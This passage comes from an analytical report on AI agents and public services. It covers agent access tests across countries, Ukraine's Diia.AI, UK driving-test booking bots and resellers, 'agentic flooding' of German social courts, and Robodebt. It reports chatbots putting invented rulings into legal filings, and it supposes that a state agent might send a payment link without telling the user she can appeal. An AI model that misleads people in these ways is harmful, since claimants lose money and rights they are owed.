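For the first measure, the researchers asked four models (GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek) about 20 services. In each conversation, they first asked a question such as "How do I renew my ID?", then whether there was a website, and finally about a detail such as how long the process takes. Two of the models scored the answers out of 10, but never their own. An answer could earn up to three points each for citing a working official source, being specific and going into depth, and one for being open about uncertainty.

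The second measure used one task, getting a birth certificate, and stopped where the website required a login. Some agents read the page's underlying code and others worked from screenshots. Each agent scored its own attempt out of 10, and another model checked the score against the logs.

In every country, the score for describing services was higher than the average score for reaching them, by a mean of 2.37 points. South Africa scored 8.44 for description and 3.33 for reach, and Saudi Arabia had an equally large gap. Côte d'Ivoire had the smallest, at 0.49. The gap was no smaller in rich countries than in poor ones, so Jordan and colleagues suspect that how a government builds its website matters more than its budget.

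The gap is consistent, but its size means less than that consistency suggests, because the two scores come from different tasks and marking schemes. One part of the agents' score was for interfaces built for machines, and 84% of the scores on that part were zero, while nearly every chat answer got its point for openness about uncertainty. If each country is judged by its better type of agent instead of the average, the result reverses for Estonia, where agents that read the website's code scored 9.07.

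The comparisons between countries are more useful. The UN's index of digital government explains 69% of the variation in how well AI describes a country's services, but only about a quarter of the variation in whether agents can reach them. A government can therefore rank high on the usual measures and still have a website that stops agents. The test itself may have caused some of those failures, because all the code-reading agents connected from one region of the United States, and a website may treat foreign visitors differently.

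A high score for description doesn't prove that the answers were right. Checking 20 services in 166 countries by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers scored whether an answer had an official source behind it. In low-income countries, models still gave detailed answers but often linked to a wrong or dead address. A citizen who trusts such an answer could end up on an unofficial site that charges for a free form.

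Estonia came first overall and the UK fifth. Ukraine is not in the ranking, although Jordan and colleagues mention Diia.AI as an early example of a government agent. Diia.AI wouldn't need to pass their test, because its users sign in before the conversation starts. For private agents, they suggest a register of certified agents and a way for citizens to grant them digital powers of attorney, similar to delegation tokens. They also advise governments to make information easier to reach while keeping protections around logins and payments.

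### Whether a state agent would tell someone to appeal

The nurse doesn't have to share a password with Diia.AI or prove that it acts for her. The government runs both the website and the agent, so it doesn't need to detect or block the agent as HMRC does with outside tools. The government can also limit the agent to the services it has built. But she may need to argue with the same government that provides her agent.

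Suppose a user sold her car in April and receives a fine for something the new owner did in May. Diia.AI sends her the date, the violation, the amount and a way to pay. The date may be enough for her to notice the mistake. A good human adviser would also tell her that she can contest the fine and what the deadline is.

The ministry's announcement of this feature mentions only the notice and the payment link, and Dovhaniuk's account adds only the receipt. Neither mentions contesting the fine, but this is weak evidence that Diia.AI leaves it out, since a launch announcement naturally advertises the quick part of the process. Diia.AI may explain how to contest a fine if a user asks. But a user who doesn't know she can object is unlikely to ask, while Diia.AI sends her the payment link unprompted.

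Nobody appears to have published a test of whether Diia.AI tells people about appeals. Researchers could run one at little cost by giving it invented cases, such as this fine or a refused benefit, and recording whether it mentions the right to object and the deadline. They would need to ask each question several times, because Fedorov warns that Diia.AI may answer identical questions differently. He presents this as flexibility, but two people with the same refusal should both be told that they can appeal. User ratings wouldn't show whether this happens, since someone who quickly pays a fine she didn't owe may well rate the service highly.

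The digital ministry, which runs the agent, doesn't decide most claims itself, so it has less reason than a benefits agency to discourage appeals. But it may be moving closer to enforcement. *Про реалізацію експериментального проекту стосовно здійснення електронного судочинства* (2026), a draft resolution of the Cabinet of Ministers of Ukraine, would approve the ministry's proposal for a two-year trial in which AI processes some administrative-offence cases, a category that includes traffic fines. The ministry could then supply both the assistant that delivers a fine and technology that helps decide the case.

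Claimants may also tell a state agent things they would not tell an official. Diia saves the text of conversations so that users can return to them. The ministry's privacy assurances mostly concern what reaches Google's model. They don't make clear whether a tax inspector could read a chat in which someone asks what happens to people who haven't declared cash wages. People who ask a chatbot awkward questions because it isn't an official may be less frank with one the government runs.

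If the agent gives wrong advice, the user may still bear the loss. Uzbekistan's state portal, the Single Portal of Interactive Public Services, warns in its *Information on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* that its AI assistant's answers are advisory and may be inaccurate or out of date. This warning is sensible for a chatbot but harder to defend once an agent carries out the service, because the user can't check each step against an official source before the agent takes it.

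### Benefits paid without a claim

Defenders of state agents can reply that private ones have divided loyalties too. An AI company may earn money by steering users towards its own products, and a free agent needs some source of funding. A government agent can use records that no private agent can see, and could tell people about support they would not have looked for. Ukraine's ministry wants to provide services to people "even before they request them", and has described an assistant that suggests grants to someone registering a business.

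This help goes furthest when people don't have to apply at all. Since 2015, Austria has paid family allowance after most births without waiting for parents to apply. Since 2019, Estonia has offered new parents their family benefits, and they only have to confirm the offer. Neither scheme needs a language model, because the birth register supplies the main fact and ordinary software applies the rule.

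For benefits like these, nobody has to prove that an agent is authorized to act or check a form for answers it guessed. The money also reaches people who wrongly believe they don't qualify, which is a common reason people miss out on SNAP. Agencies would have fewer applications to process, which will matter more if AI increases the number submitted.

This works only where the state already has the facts. A government knows that a child has been born, but it may not know what rent the cleaner pays, who shares her meals or that she lost half her hours last week, so somebody still has to ask her.

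Automatic payment also makes it harder for people to notice that they have been wrongly left out. An agency that refuses the cleaner's application has to tell her, and she can appeal. But if its software fails to identify her as eligible for an automatic payment, she may receive no letter and never learn that she was entitled to one. A state agent that relies on the same records would probably miss her eligibility too.

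One remedy would be to put the state's agent under an office with a duty to help claimants, like the Taxpayer Advocate Service in the US. Another would be to let people authorize an outside agent to read the same records, so it could check the government's conclusion against what the claimant knows about her own life.

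## Driving tests and building permits: third parties applying for others

Each driving test appointment can go to only one learner, so if software finds an early appointment for one person, somebody else has to wait longer. This differs from an allowance that a state pays to every family with a new baby, where one family's payment does not reduce another's.

### How software came to book driving tests

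The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) tests learner drivers in England, Scotland and Wales. It could not provide about 1.1 million tests because of the pandemic, and demand has since grown for other reasons too, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025). The reported waiting time rose from just over five weeks in February 2020 to 22 weeks in September 2025. By then, 70% of permanent test centres had a waiting time of 24 weeks, the furthest ahead anyone can book.

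DVSA releases most driving test appointments at 6am on Mondays, first come, first served. Others become available during the week as learners cancel or reschedule. Two kinds of business grew up around this system. Cancellation checkers use bots to watch for free appointments, then alert the learner or change her booking for her. Resellers book appointments in other learners' names and sell them on.

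Resellers relied on a booking system that did not check that the person using a licence number was its holder, and that let instructors swap appointments between learners. Some learners had more than 100 swaps made in their names, sometimes without their knowledge. Swaps rose from 39,000 in 2019 to 327,000 in 2024, equal to 17% of all tests. Instructors also used swaps legitimately, to put forward whichever pupil was most ready.

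The official fee for a driving test is £62 on weekdays, which is less than the £86 or so that a test costs DVSA to provide. Some learners paid up to £500. When DVSA asked the public for evidence, 31% of the 21,656 people who answered the question said they had used a reseller. The share among all learners may well be lower, because people with a grievance are more likely to respond.

The shortage also led some learners without bots to book before their first lesson, and others to take any free appointment in the country and plan to move it later. In September 2025, people with tests booked in Inverness lived an average of 133 kilometres away, though a few were probably students. DVSA could no longer tell how many people really wanted a test or where they wanted to take it.

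The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency tried to keep bots off its booking site with protective software, but bot developers got round one key defence within a day. The agency also closed 880 business accounts in the first nine months of 2025. The National Audit Office reports that daily requests to the site still rose from about 10 million to 50 million in the year to September 2025.

### The rules since 2026

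DVSA then restricted who could book. The official guidance, *Changes to driving test booking rules in 2026*, lists the new rules for car tests and their start dates.

| Subject | Old rule | New rule | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to a booking | Up to six | Two, including swaps | 31 March 2026 |
| Who may book and manage a test | The learner or their instructor | Only the learner | 12 May 2026 |
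| Unofficial services that search for appointments | Allowed | Not allowed | 12 May 2026 |
| Where a learner may move a test | Any centre | The three nearest centres, or the one first booked | 9 June 2026 |

It is now against the law to book a driving test for someone else. Changing, swapping or cancelling one for them only breaches the booking service's terms, according to DVSA's *End of the road for unofficial driving test booking services* (2026). Two learners can still swap tests by phoning DVSA, as long as both are available at the same time to confirm who they are and that they agree. DVSA does not help learners find someone to swap with. A learner who has used both permitted changes can cancel and book again, which resets the limit.

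Learners booking online only have to declare that they are the person taking the test. DVSA's *Changes to the driving test booking rules* (2026) confirmed that the agency was adding no other identity checks "at this stage". A program with a learner's details can make that declaration as easily as the agents in Propel's test ticked the box on the SNAP form.

DVSA therefore looks for suspicious behaviour. An early update, DVSA's *New driving test booking rules*, says the agency had suspended online booking for 1,178 licence numbers, suspended seven business accounts and reported apps to Apple and Google. According to DVSA's *Driving test booking*, suspensions are for activity that "does not look like normal personal use". A suspension lasts 12 months. The learner keeps any test she has booked but must make changes by phone, on weekdays between 8am and 5pm. She can ask for a review but must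 explain why she believes she followed the rules. DVSA aims to finish the review within 10 working days.

These rules also apply to learners who have no interest in reselling. If an apprentice asked his own AI agent to check for an earlier test every hour while he was at work, he would be breaking the ban on automated searching, and he, not the agent's maker, would lose online access. If the agent also booked the test, a lawyer might argue that the apprentice had booked it himself with a tool, much as the American appeals court treated Perplexity's shopping agent. That would answer the charge of booking for someone else, but using the agent would still breach the terms.

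DVSA's *Driving test appointments* tells learners who want an earlier date to keep looking, and says DVSA cannot notify them when one appears. It also warns them not to search too often in a short period. The apprentice has to search by hand between jobs, a task software does well, and he is competing with people who have more free time.

### Effects so far

DVSA publishes two waiting times, which moved in opposite directions after the changes. The older measure is the number of weeks until the first week with at least 10% of its appointments free. It fell from 22.1 weeks at the end of March to 20.7 at the end of July, according to DVSA's *Listening, learning, changing* (2026). The newer measure, the median time between booking a test and taking it, rose from 9.0 weeks to 11.1.

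DVSA expected the rise because it had closed off unofficial ways of finding earlier tests. Presumably, more learners now keep the distant date they first booked. The median had fallen to 10.3 weeks for tests taken in October.

The fall in the older measure is also hard to attribute to the booking rules. In July DVSA had 157 more full-time equivalent examiners than a year earlier and carried out 197,295 tests, a monthly record. More tests would have freed up appointments under the old rules too. *Driving test wait times finally dip below 20 weeks* (Jervis, 2026) also links October's shorter waits to the roughly 2.16 million tests over the previous year.

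DVSA had told instructors that the reforms were meant to make booking fairer, not directly to shorten waits. Knowing how many learners still buy appointments and what they pay would help show whether booking has become fairer, but DVSA does not appear to have published either figure since the rules changed.

### 100 slots and 150 applicants

Bots can make booking less fair without changing the average wait. Suppose 150 learners want the 100 tests at one centre in a given week. If nobody has an agent and luck decides who gets through first, each learner has a 67% chance of getting one.

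If 150 learners compete for 100 driving tests and 30 of them have agents that always book first, all 30 get a test. The other 120 compete for the remaining 70, so their chance of getting one falls from 67% to 58%. Without agents, the 30 would have got about 20 tests by luck, so the agents take about ten tests from the other learners.

| Learners with agents | Their chance of a test | Everyone else's chance | Tests taken |
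|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 67% | 100 |
| 30 | 100% | 58% | 100 |
| 60 | 100% | 44% | 100 |
| 100 | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| 150 | 67% | – | 100 |

In the last row, all the learners have agents and are back where they started, except that they may be paying for the agents and the website gets far more traffic. But no learner can safely give up her agent, because she would then be the only one without one. A reseller makes this worse by holding appointments it doesn't need and charging for them.

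Agents can help by filling appointments that would otherwise go unused, which is a fair defence of cancellation checkers but not of resellers. In 2024–25, about 258,000 of the 1.96 million tests that DVSA provided did not take place, and learners had cancelled 84,901 of those through the booking system. DVSA can't tell how many cancelled appointments other learners take up. If five of the 100 tests in the example would have gone unused and agents fill them, five more people take a test and nobody is worse off.

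SNAP has no fixed number of places. If 150 households qualify, 100 apply unaided and agents help another 30, 130 households receive food assistance and the first 100 lose no benefits. They may wait longer for a decision if the extra claims arrive faster than caseworkers can handle them, but an agency can hire more staff or simplify the form without turning anyone away. A ban on agents protects other learners in a queue for driving tests, but for SNAP it would mostly keep eligible people from getting help.

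### Building permits and the people who file for owners

Building permits are closer to SNAP. A city doesn't normally issue a fixed number of them, and an owner whose plans meet the rules can generally expect approval. But the time officials have to review plans is scarce.

Property owners in large American cities have long paid permit expeditors to deal with building officials. Suppose a couple in New York want to turn their basement into a flat. An architect draws the plans, and an expeditor works out which forms the city needs, files them, tracks the application and passes on any corrections the reviewer asks for. New York requires expeditors to register as filing representatives, and a higher class of registration lets them discuss plans with the city's examiners.

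The expeditor can't sign for the other parties. The architect or engineer signs and seals the plans and is professionally responsible for them, while the owner signs a separate statement. The expeditor can enter much of the information in the city's online system, but the owner and the architect sign through their own accounts, so the city can see who did what.

An AI tool could fit into the expeditor's part of this arrangement without changing who signs. PermitFlow, an American company, sells builders software that uses AI to identify the permits a project needs, prepare the applications and track them. Archistar, an Australian company, makes software that checks plans against local rules before the owner submits them. California arranged for people rebuilding after the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 to use it.

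There appear to be no independent figures for how often applications prepared with these tools pass the first review, or how many corrections reviewers ask for. An approval rate reported by a company would mean little without the rate for similar projects filed by people, because a tool used mostly for water heater permits will look better than an expeditor who handles apartment blocks. Cities already record each round of corrections, so they could publish this comparison if applicants said which tool they had used.

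If the tools do reduce errors, other applicants should benefit. A reviewer with 40 hours a week can finish eight applications if each takes five hours over several rounds of corrections, but 20 if each takes two. The gain disappears if the tools make plausible mistakes that take longer to find, or if they lead owners to file plans they would once have dropped. Neighbours can also use AI to write objections.

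### Banning, licensing or changing the queue

A ban like DVSA's is quick to introduce and makes reselling riskier, but this one also stopped much legitimate help. Instructors can no longer book tests for pupils or see which dates are free, though they can still set their own available hours. A friend or support worker can help a learner with a disability, but only if they are with the learner. DVSA now plans to build and test a way for learners who need support to appoint someone to act for them. It would have been better to have this in place before the ban.

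The ban also doesn't change the fact that appointments go to whoever books them first, so a developer whose bot can pass for a patient human still has customers.

Licensing would let an agency choose its third parties and remove those that misbehave. Britain had already tried a version of this by letting only instructors and certain training businesses hold accounts to book tests for others. DVSA forbade them to use robotic search tools or to book for learners they did not teach, but resellers still gained access. DVSA had more than 11,000 registered business accounts and assumed each was legitimate until something suggested otherwise. Some instructors whose details turned up in its investigations said their accounts had been compromised.

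Better checks would have helped, but even an honest licensed booker has reason to take appointments early for its own customers. Licensing suits building permits better than driving tests, because expeditors have no appointments to hoard and a city can remove a source of bad applications by revoking a careless expeditor's registration. A maker of AI permit tools could register on the same terms, as long as the owner and the architect still sign for themselves.

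For driving tests, the most promising policy is to stop rewarding speed. DVSA could let learners apply at any time during a week, listing the centres and dates that suit them, and then draw names at random. An agent that applied at one second past six on Monday would have no advantage over a person who applied on Thursday evening. Learners who missed out could get priority in the next draw. Alternatively, each centre could keep a waiting list and offer cancelled appointments to the next person on it, so learners would not need to keep checking for them.

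DVSA already allows only one car test booking per licence number, so a learner couldn't improve her odds in the draw by entering many times. DVSA would still have to confirm that the licence holder had made the application, or resellers would enter with other people's numbers. Appointments would also have to be hard to transfer, so that a learner who couldn't make her date would give it back for the next person instead of selling it.

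An instructor proposed a waiting list of this kind in a comment on the August announcement. DVSA replied that it would be a significant change, and that the current system lets learners choose when to take their test. Losing that choice would matter, especially to someone who needs an instructor and a car on the same morning, but DVSA could reduce the loss by asking for preferred dates. People might also join a list long before they were ready, but some already book before their first lesson. DVSA has a little experience with a similar system, because learners at some centres that don't open every day can put their test on hold until the agency finds them a date.

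None of these policies creates more tests, so the 50 learners in the example will still wait until examiners have time for them. But with a draw or a list, DVSA could safely allow the apprentice's agent. The agent could enter his preferences, check an offered date against his work calendar and accept it for him, without taking a test from anyone who had applied by hand.

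## Surges in claims and complaints attributed to AI

Most public services, unlike driving tests, don't have a fixed number of places, but officials still have to read every claim, objection and complaint. AI makes all of these easier to write. Schmitz and colleagues call the resulting surges "agentic flooding", and in August 2026 they published 84 possible cases.

Agentic flooding is defined as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains the service. The definition treats ordinary chatbots that can search the web as agents, so a man who has ChatGPT draft a complaint and then posts it himself is using an agent. Flooding is quantitative when more requests arrive and qualitative when each request becomes longer or more complicated.

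### How the researchers found 84 cases

Schmitz and colleagues scanned 13 areas of government in 12 countries, including Germany, Australia, Brazil and Japan. For each area in each country, a language model searched the web and listed services that people using AI might be flooding, 2,288 in all. Models also gathered and reviewed the evidence, and a researcher checked their work and made the final decisions. The model calls cost about $200.

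A service had to pass three tests. First, there had to be a plausible, specific way for AI to reduce the effort of making a request. Second, evidence had to show that demand had changed in a way that fitted this explanation, and a rise in requests was not enough by itself. Third, the agency or a reputable outside source had to have attributed the change to AI. Fewer than one candidate in 20 passed, and the third test ruled out the most. The remaining cases came from 11 countries.

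| Finding | Cases out of 84 |
|---|---|
| Officials said AI was involved | 58 (69%) |
| Only outside sources, such as news outlets, said so | 26 (31%) |
| More requests arrived | 50 (60%) |
| Requests became longer or more complex | 76 (90%) |
| Both | 42 (50%) |
| People used AI mainly to produce text cheaply | About 73 (87%) |

Courts and legal services accounted for 19 cases, complaints to regulators for ten and benefits for nine.

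### Why the cases can't show what AI caused

Schmitz and colleagues collected services where somebody had blamed AI for a rise in demand, but no comparison group of services where people use AI just as much and demand has stayed flat. They have yearly figures for only 25 cases, and some of the rises began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Demand for public services also rises when the economy weakens, a law changes or an agency refuses more claims. The researchers state that their method can't show how much of any rise AI caused.

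They argue that any other explanation would require officials in many countries to have made the same mistake independently. But those officials read the same news, so their conclusions may not be independent. If a court's caseload rises in the same year that long, fluent, oddly similar letters begin to arrive, its judges will connect the two.

The evidence that AI has made requests longer and more complicated is much stronger than the evidence that it has made them more numerous, because judges and officials can read the requests but can't tell whether the senders would have written without AI.

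Studying the filings would provide better evidence. In US federal courts, where filings are public, researchers cited by Schmitz and colleagues found a sharp rise since 2022 in the share and the length of cases that people bring without a lawyer. Other courts could compare filings from people with and without lawyers. If only filings from people without lawyers surged, AI would be a more likely cause than a weak economy.

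### When a claim becomes worth making

A simple model explains why cheap writing could raise demand. A person files when:

chance of success × benefit > cost of filing

Suppose a British homeowner has a 10% chance of winning £200 by appealing against her council tax band, which determines her local property tax. The appeal is worth £20 to her on average. If it takes an evening of her time, which she values at £30, she won't bother, but if an AI agent can do it for 12p, she will.

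The 12p figure comes from Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, in which Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, describes asking an agent whether his tax band was fair. The agent told him his band was higher than all his neighbours' and suggested next steps. Loosemore stopped there and did not appeal, so the 12p is his estimate for an appeal.

When filing costs £30, an appeal for £200 is worth making only if the chance of success is above 15%. When filing costs 12p, a chance of one in 1,600 is enough. Cheaper filing therefore brings in many weak claims, but some of them succeed. Suppose 1,000 homeowners could each win £200, and 200 of them have a 60% chance while the other 800 have a 10% chance. If they file only when they expect to gain, the 200 with stronger claims would file at £30, and about 120 would win. At 12p, all 1,000 would file, and about 200 would win.

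| | Filing costs £30 | Filing costs 12p |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 200 | 1,000 |
| Successful appeals | 120 | 200 |
| Success rate | 60% | 20% |

Eighty more people have won money they were owed, but the tax office may well think AI is sending it junk, because it has five times as much work and the success rate of claims has fallen by two-thirds.

Filing is much harder for some people than for others, and an AI agent helps the people who find it hardest the most. A man who reads the official language poorly might need several days for a form that takes his neighbour an evening, and might give up a claim that would almost certainly have succeeded.

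People also act on what they believe their chances are, and a chatbot can mislead them about those chances. The British civic technology charity mySociety points out in *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) that a chatbot may even propose the complaint. Schmitz and colleagues accept that stigma and other pressures also affect individuals, but think the model often describes whole populations well. Making requests easier raised demand before chatbots existed. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%.

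### Urgent cases in Germany's social courts

Germany's social courts hear disputes over benefits, pensions and health insurance. Claimants pay no court fees and don't need a lawyer. Those who can't wait for a full judgment, perhaps because an agency has stopped their benefits, can apply for an urgent provisional ruling.

The social court in Duisburg, Germany, received 1,080 urgent applications in 2025, up 53.2% from 2024, according to its *Pressebericht 2025* (2026). Its president, Andreas Ostheimer, believes AI was largely responsible. Many applicants had no lawyer and used AI because of a language barrier or because specialists in this area of law are scarce. Their letters were often extremely long, and judges regularly found invented rulings in them. Some submissions to German social courts have exceeded 4,000 pages.

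Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026) reports on a survey by a judges' journal, which found that urgent cases across Germany rose by 47% in 2025 and ordinary lawsuits by 10%. Nobody knows how many of these applications AI wrote. Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) explains that people rarely label them as AI-written, so courts rely on their judges' impressions. The federal government said in an answer published by the Bundestag, the German parliament, that it had no concrete findings of a current increase in AI-written briefs.

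Some of the rise had other causes. Sozialgericht Duisburg itself describes a run of mostly urgent cases about assistants for children in nurseries, after a regional authority changed how it approved these assistants. *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026), from Hesse's higher social court (Hessisches Landessozialgericht), points to living costs and heavier use of benefits.

New cases at Hesse's social courts had also been falling for years before the recent rise. The courts received 20,330 in 2025, nearly 20% more than in 2024 but fewer than in any year from 2016 to 2020. In the first quarter of 2026, new cases were 46% above the same quarter of 2025. If each quarter of 2026 brought as many cases as the first, the year's total would be about 24,500, still below 2018 and 2019.

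The courts coped fairly well in 2025. Duisburg's backlog grew by only 4.4%, and its average lawsuit took 13.65 months, down from 14.8. Hesse decided urgent cases faster than in 2024, though its ordinary lawsuits took slightly longer.

Urgent cases against jobcentres, which pay basic income support, rose by 125% between January and July this year compared with the same period last year, according to figures from welfare-rights groups and a lawyers' association cited in *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026). The president of Germany's highest social court has warned that such cases could block the justice system, according to *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* (Rath, 2026).

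It's unclear how many of the extra applications deserve to succeed. In Saxony, claimants won at least partly in 24.42% of urgent rulings in 2025, down from 26.05% in 2024, according to the state's press service, Medienservice Sachsen. A large number of hopeless applications should have lowered the rate further, but the rate excludes withdrawn applications.

Judges in Hesse are less sympathetic. Claimants there won at least partly in 16% of urgent rulings, and the Hessisches Landessozialgericht complains of hopeless and sometimes absurd demands. Some people answer the court's questions with more AI-written text containing new false citations, and trust the AI's legal opinion over the court's. They file partly because AI makes writing easy, but also because they greatly overestimate their chances.

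### Information requests in Australia, property valuations in the Netherlands

Australia's federal government has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, in which people ask to see official records. Schmitz and colleagues report that the government cited a wave of AI-generated requests as a reason. Opposition politicians called the wider changes undemocratic. A short request can require officials to search thousands of documents, so the effort of writing one is a poor guide to the work it creates for them.

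Every requester would have to pay a fee, even someone who asks one simple question. British law is more selective and lets public bodies refuse requests that are vexatious or would cost too much to answer, as Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* notes. Parliament didn't write those rules with AI in mind, though.

Publishing the answers to information requests would also help, because the next person may not need to ask. Anyone can read earlier requests and replies on WhatDoTheyKnow, a website run by mySociety. An AI agent could easily search such an archive before sending a new request.

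In the Netherlands, municipalities value homes for tax purposes, and owners can object to the valuation. Schmitz and colleagues count these objections among their more serious cases, because a successful objection is worth money. Companies also file them on owners' behalf. A narrow reform stopped these companies from collecting fees for certain types of request. This gave them less reason to file weak objections, and the reform did not charge owners for objecting.

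*When AI floods government services* (2026), from the Dutch research institute TNO, also reports that municipalities are receiving more objections. It describes a court case in which a municipality and the court spent a great deal of time refuting arguments based on sources that didn't exist. Schmitz collaborated on the article, so it is not independent support for his dataset.

### Planning and consultation responses

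Councils and ministries have often treated the number of responses to a consultation as a rough measure of public feeling. AI makes this measure much less useful.

A go-kart track in Sydney was at risk of losing its lease in a dispute over its car park. Its supporters used AI to help them send the council 3,682 submissions; the previous record was 800. The operator boasted that staff would need 45 days to read the 345,000 words, according to RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood*. At an ordinary reading speed, it would take about 25 hours, so any longer delay would have to come from recording, checking and answering the submissions, which averaged under 100 words each.

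mySociety describes planning disputes as zero-sum, because one side wins when the other loses. If objectors use AI to write more letters, supporters have to do the same, and neither side gains.

Authorities in Germany and Japan have dismissed consultation responses in batches, and Japan has also blocked submissions from certain internet addresses. Dismissing a batch is reasonable if it contains thousands of copies of the same letter. But one resident might use the same AI tool as everyone else and be the only person to mention that a field floods every winter. Officials need to sort responses by the facts they contain as well as by their wording.

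RadicalxChange proposes software that looks for opinions shared by people who usually disagree, so that ten thousand letters making the same point would count as one view. The organisation wants to pilot this in the US Congress, where members need to know what voters think. The software is less suited to planning applications, because a single letter about flooding may be a good reason to refuse permission even if nobody else agrees with it.

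### Valid, mistaken and dishonest claims

Most of the 84 cases involve ordinary people acting in good faith. Some have a valid claim that they would once have given up as too much work. Others believe an argument that a chatbot invented. A smaller number of cases involve dishonesty. In Brazil, people tried to obtain disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates, and in the US, organised campaigns challenged other people's voter registrations in bulk.

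An agency can check a suspicious medical certificate with the doctor named on it, limit how many challenges one person may file, and use software to look up every ruling that a letter cites. South Korea has introduced a service for checking whether case numbers are genuine. Charging everyone a fee would be a poor substitute, since a fraudster who expects months of disability payments will pay it.

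### Fees, redesigns and AI tools

Governments responded to the surge in about 47 of the 84 cases. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments used AI tools in 21 cases, added friction in 14 and made redesigns in 13, sometimes combining these responses. The AI tools mostly handled a single step, such as analysing opinions in responses to British local plans. The redesigns were all small. Other governments only published guidance on using AI. The researchers did not measure how well the responses worked. They consider the strain so far moderate.

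They expect agencies to usually respond by adding friction, such as fees and compulsory office visits, because it is the fastest option. An agency that already takes payments can add or raise a fee quickly, while a redesign may need several agencies, a new law and years of work. They argue that these measures also do the most harm to people who are poor or less comfortable with technology.

In November 2026, German state justice ministers called for measures against AI-generated urgent applications to the social courts, possibly including a "protective fee", according to taz. Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026) reports that Saxony's justice minister is considering a fee for lawsuits after courts there received statements of claim up to 300 pages long.

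The Hessisches Landessozialgericht makes the best case for charging court fees. It argues that people who pay nothing have little reason to drop a hopeless claim, and that other German courts charge fees but offer legal aid to those who can't afford them. The court also expects that lawyers would be paid better under a system with fees, so more of them would take these cases, shorten the arguments and talk clients out of bad claims.

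A court fee would work poorly for urgent claims to basic income support, because the people who make them say they have no money to live on. The fee would deter hardly anyone if the court exempted everyone who was poor, but without that exemption it would stop people in the greatest need from applying. Deciding who was exempt would also give judges more applications to read.

A £25 fee in the council tax example would bring the appeals back down from 1,000 to 200. It would also deter the 80 people who would have won despite having weak-looking cases. Refunding the fee to winners wouldn't change their decision. A homeowner with a 10% chance of winning £200 gains £20 on average, but she also has a 90% chance of losing the £25 fee, an average loss of £22.50.

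A German judges' association, NRV (2026), suggests helping people file better applications through an assisted online process. Frankfurt's social court is already testing a video link that lets people explain their case to a staff member, who writes it down. This addresses the length of the letters, because staff can ask for the few facts a judge needs. It takes staff time, but probably less than reading 300 pages.

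### Budgets that assume people won't claim

Agencies can reasonably complain that legislatures often set budgets on the assumption that many eligible people will never apply. For instance, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit forecasts on past take-up, according to Schmitz and colleagues.

If two-thirds of eligible people claim a benefit and AI raises the share to 90%, spending on it rises by 35%, even though every payment is correct. The agency can't raise its own budget or reduce the payments people are legally owed. Route Fifty's *AI risks creating a ‘demand machine’ for governments, report warns* (2026) reports that researchers at New America also expect AI to overwhelm existing processes in US state and local government.

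The legislature could pay for the extra claims, reduce the benefit or narrow who qualifies. Reducing the benefit would hurt people who had always claimed correctly, and could increase poverty, but voters can see such a decision and object to it. A confusing form also saves money by excluding the people who find forms hardest, which Loosemore calls "both unfair and politically convenient".

Illness makes people need money more, but it also makes forms harder to fill in. For a benefit meant for people who are ill, it is therefore hard to believe one argument for difficult forms, that people who really need the money will make the effort.

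### The three recommendations

Schmitz and colleagues want governments to start by auditing which services are most exposed. They list 13 risk factors, including how much effort a request takes, how much money is at stake and how much spare capacity the service has. An audit is cheap and doesn't require anyone to predict AI progress. But the list rests mostly on theory and earlier surges, and nobody has tested whether it predicts which services will see surges. Agencies should also record the length and outcome of requests, and whether the person had help, so they can tell a rise in valid claims from a rise in hopeless ones.

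Their second proposal is to build digital identity into the most exposed services, which would let an agency limit how many requests each person makes and fill in details it already holds. This would help against bulk voter challenges. But in 34 of the 84 cases the requests became more complex without becoming more numerous, and a limit would not stop a 4,000-page letter from one genuine claimant. Stricter identity checks would also shut out some real people, as GSA's study of face-matching products found.

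Schmitz and colleagues also recommend legal reviews to establish which responses are lawful. In many places, for example, agencies cannot legally charge people to apply for welfare. Such reviews are worth having, but they could speed up the introduction of fees, the response the researchers most want to avoid, because an agency that learns it may charge a fee can do so at once. The reviews should also cover page limits, short structured forms and automatic citation checks, so that officials have other quick measures to use.

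None of the three proposals deals with requests that agencies cause through their own mistakes. Germans filed about half a million objections to jobcentre decisions in 2025. Between a quarter and a third of completed objections succeeded at least in part, and about half of those succeeded because of an error or omission by the agency, according to figures Sell cites. If those shares apply to all the objections filed, jobcentre mistakes led to between about 64,000 and 85,000 of them. Getting those decisions right the first time would reduce objections without discouraging valid ones.

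## Robodebt and MiDAS: automated accusations by agencies

Many agencies run software that looks for claims to refuse, money to recover and people to penalise. Governments were using such systems against claimants well before citizens had AI agents. Two of them, Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, used averages and fixed rules instead of AI. In both cases, officials treated a mismatch between two records as proof of a debt or fraud unless the claimant could show otherwise.

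### Robodebt: a year's pay divided by 26

Australians on income support have to report what they earn each fortnight, because the benefit depends on that fortnight's income. The tax office usually knows only what an employer paid over a longer period. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services spread that total evenly over the fortnights. It divided a full year's pay by 26, as Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* explains. The department then compared the result with the person's own reports. If the two differed, it asked the person to explain and recorded a debt if no explanation came, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

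Suppose a warehouse worker earned A$26,000 from July to December, lost his job, and received benefits from January to June. He truthfully reported no income while on benefits.

| | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| What he earned each fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What he reported | Nothing to report, as he had no benefits | A$0 |
| What the department assumed he earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

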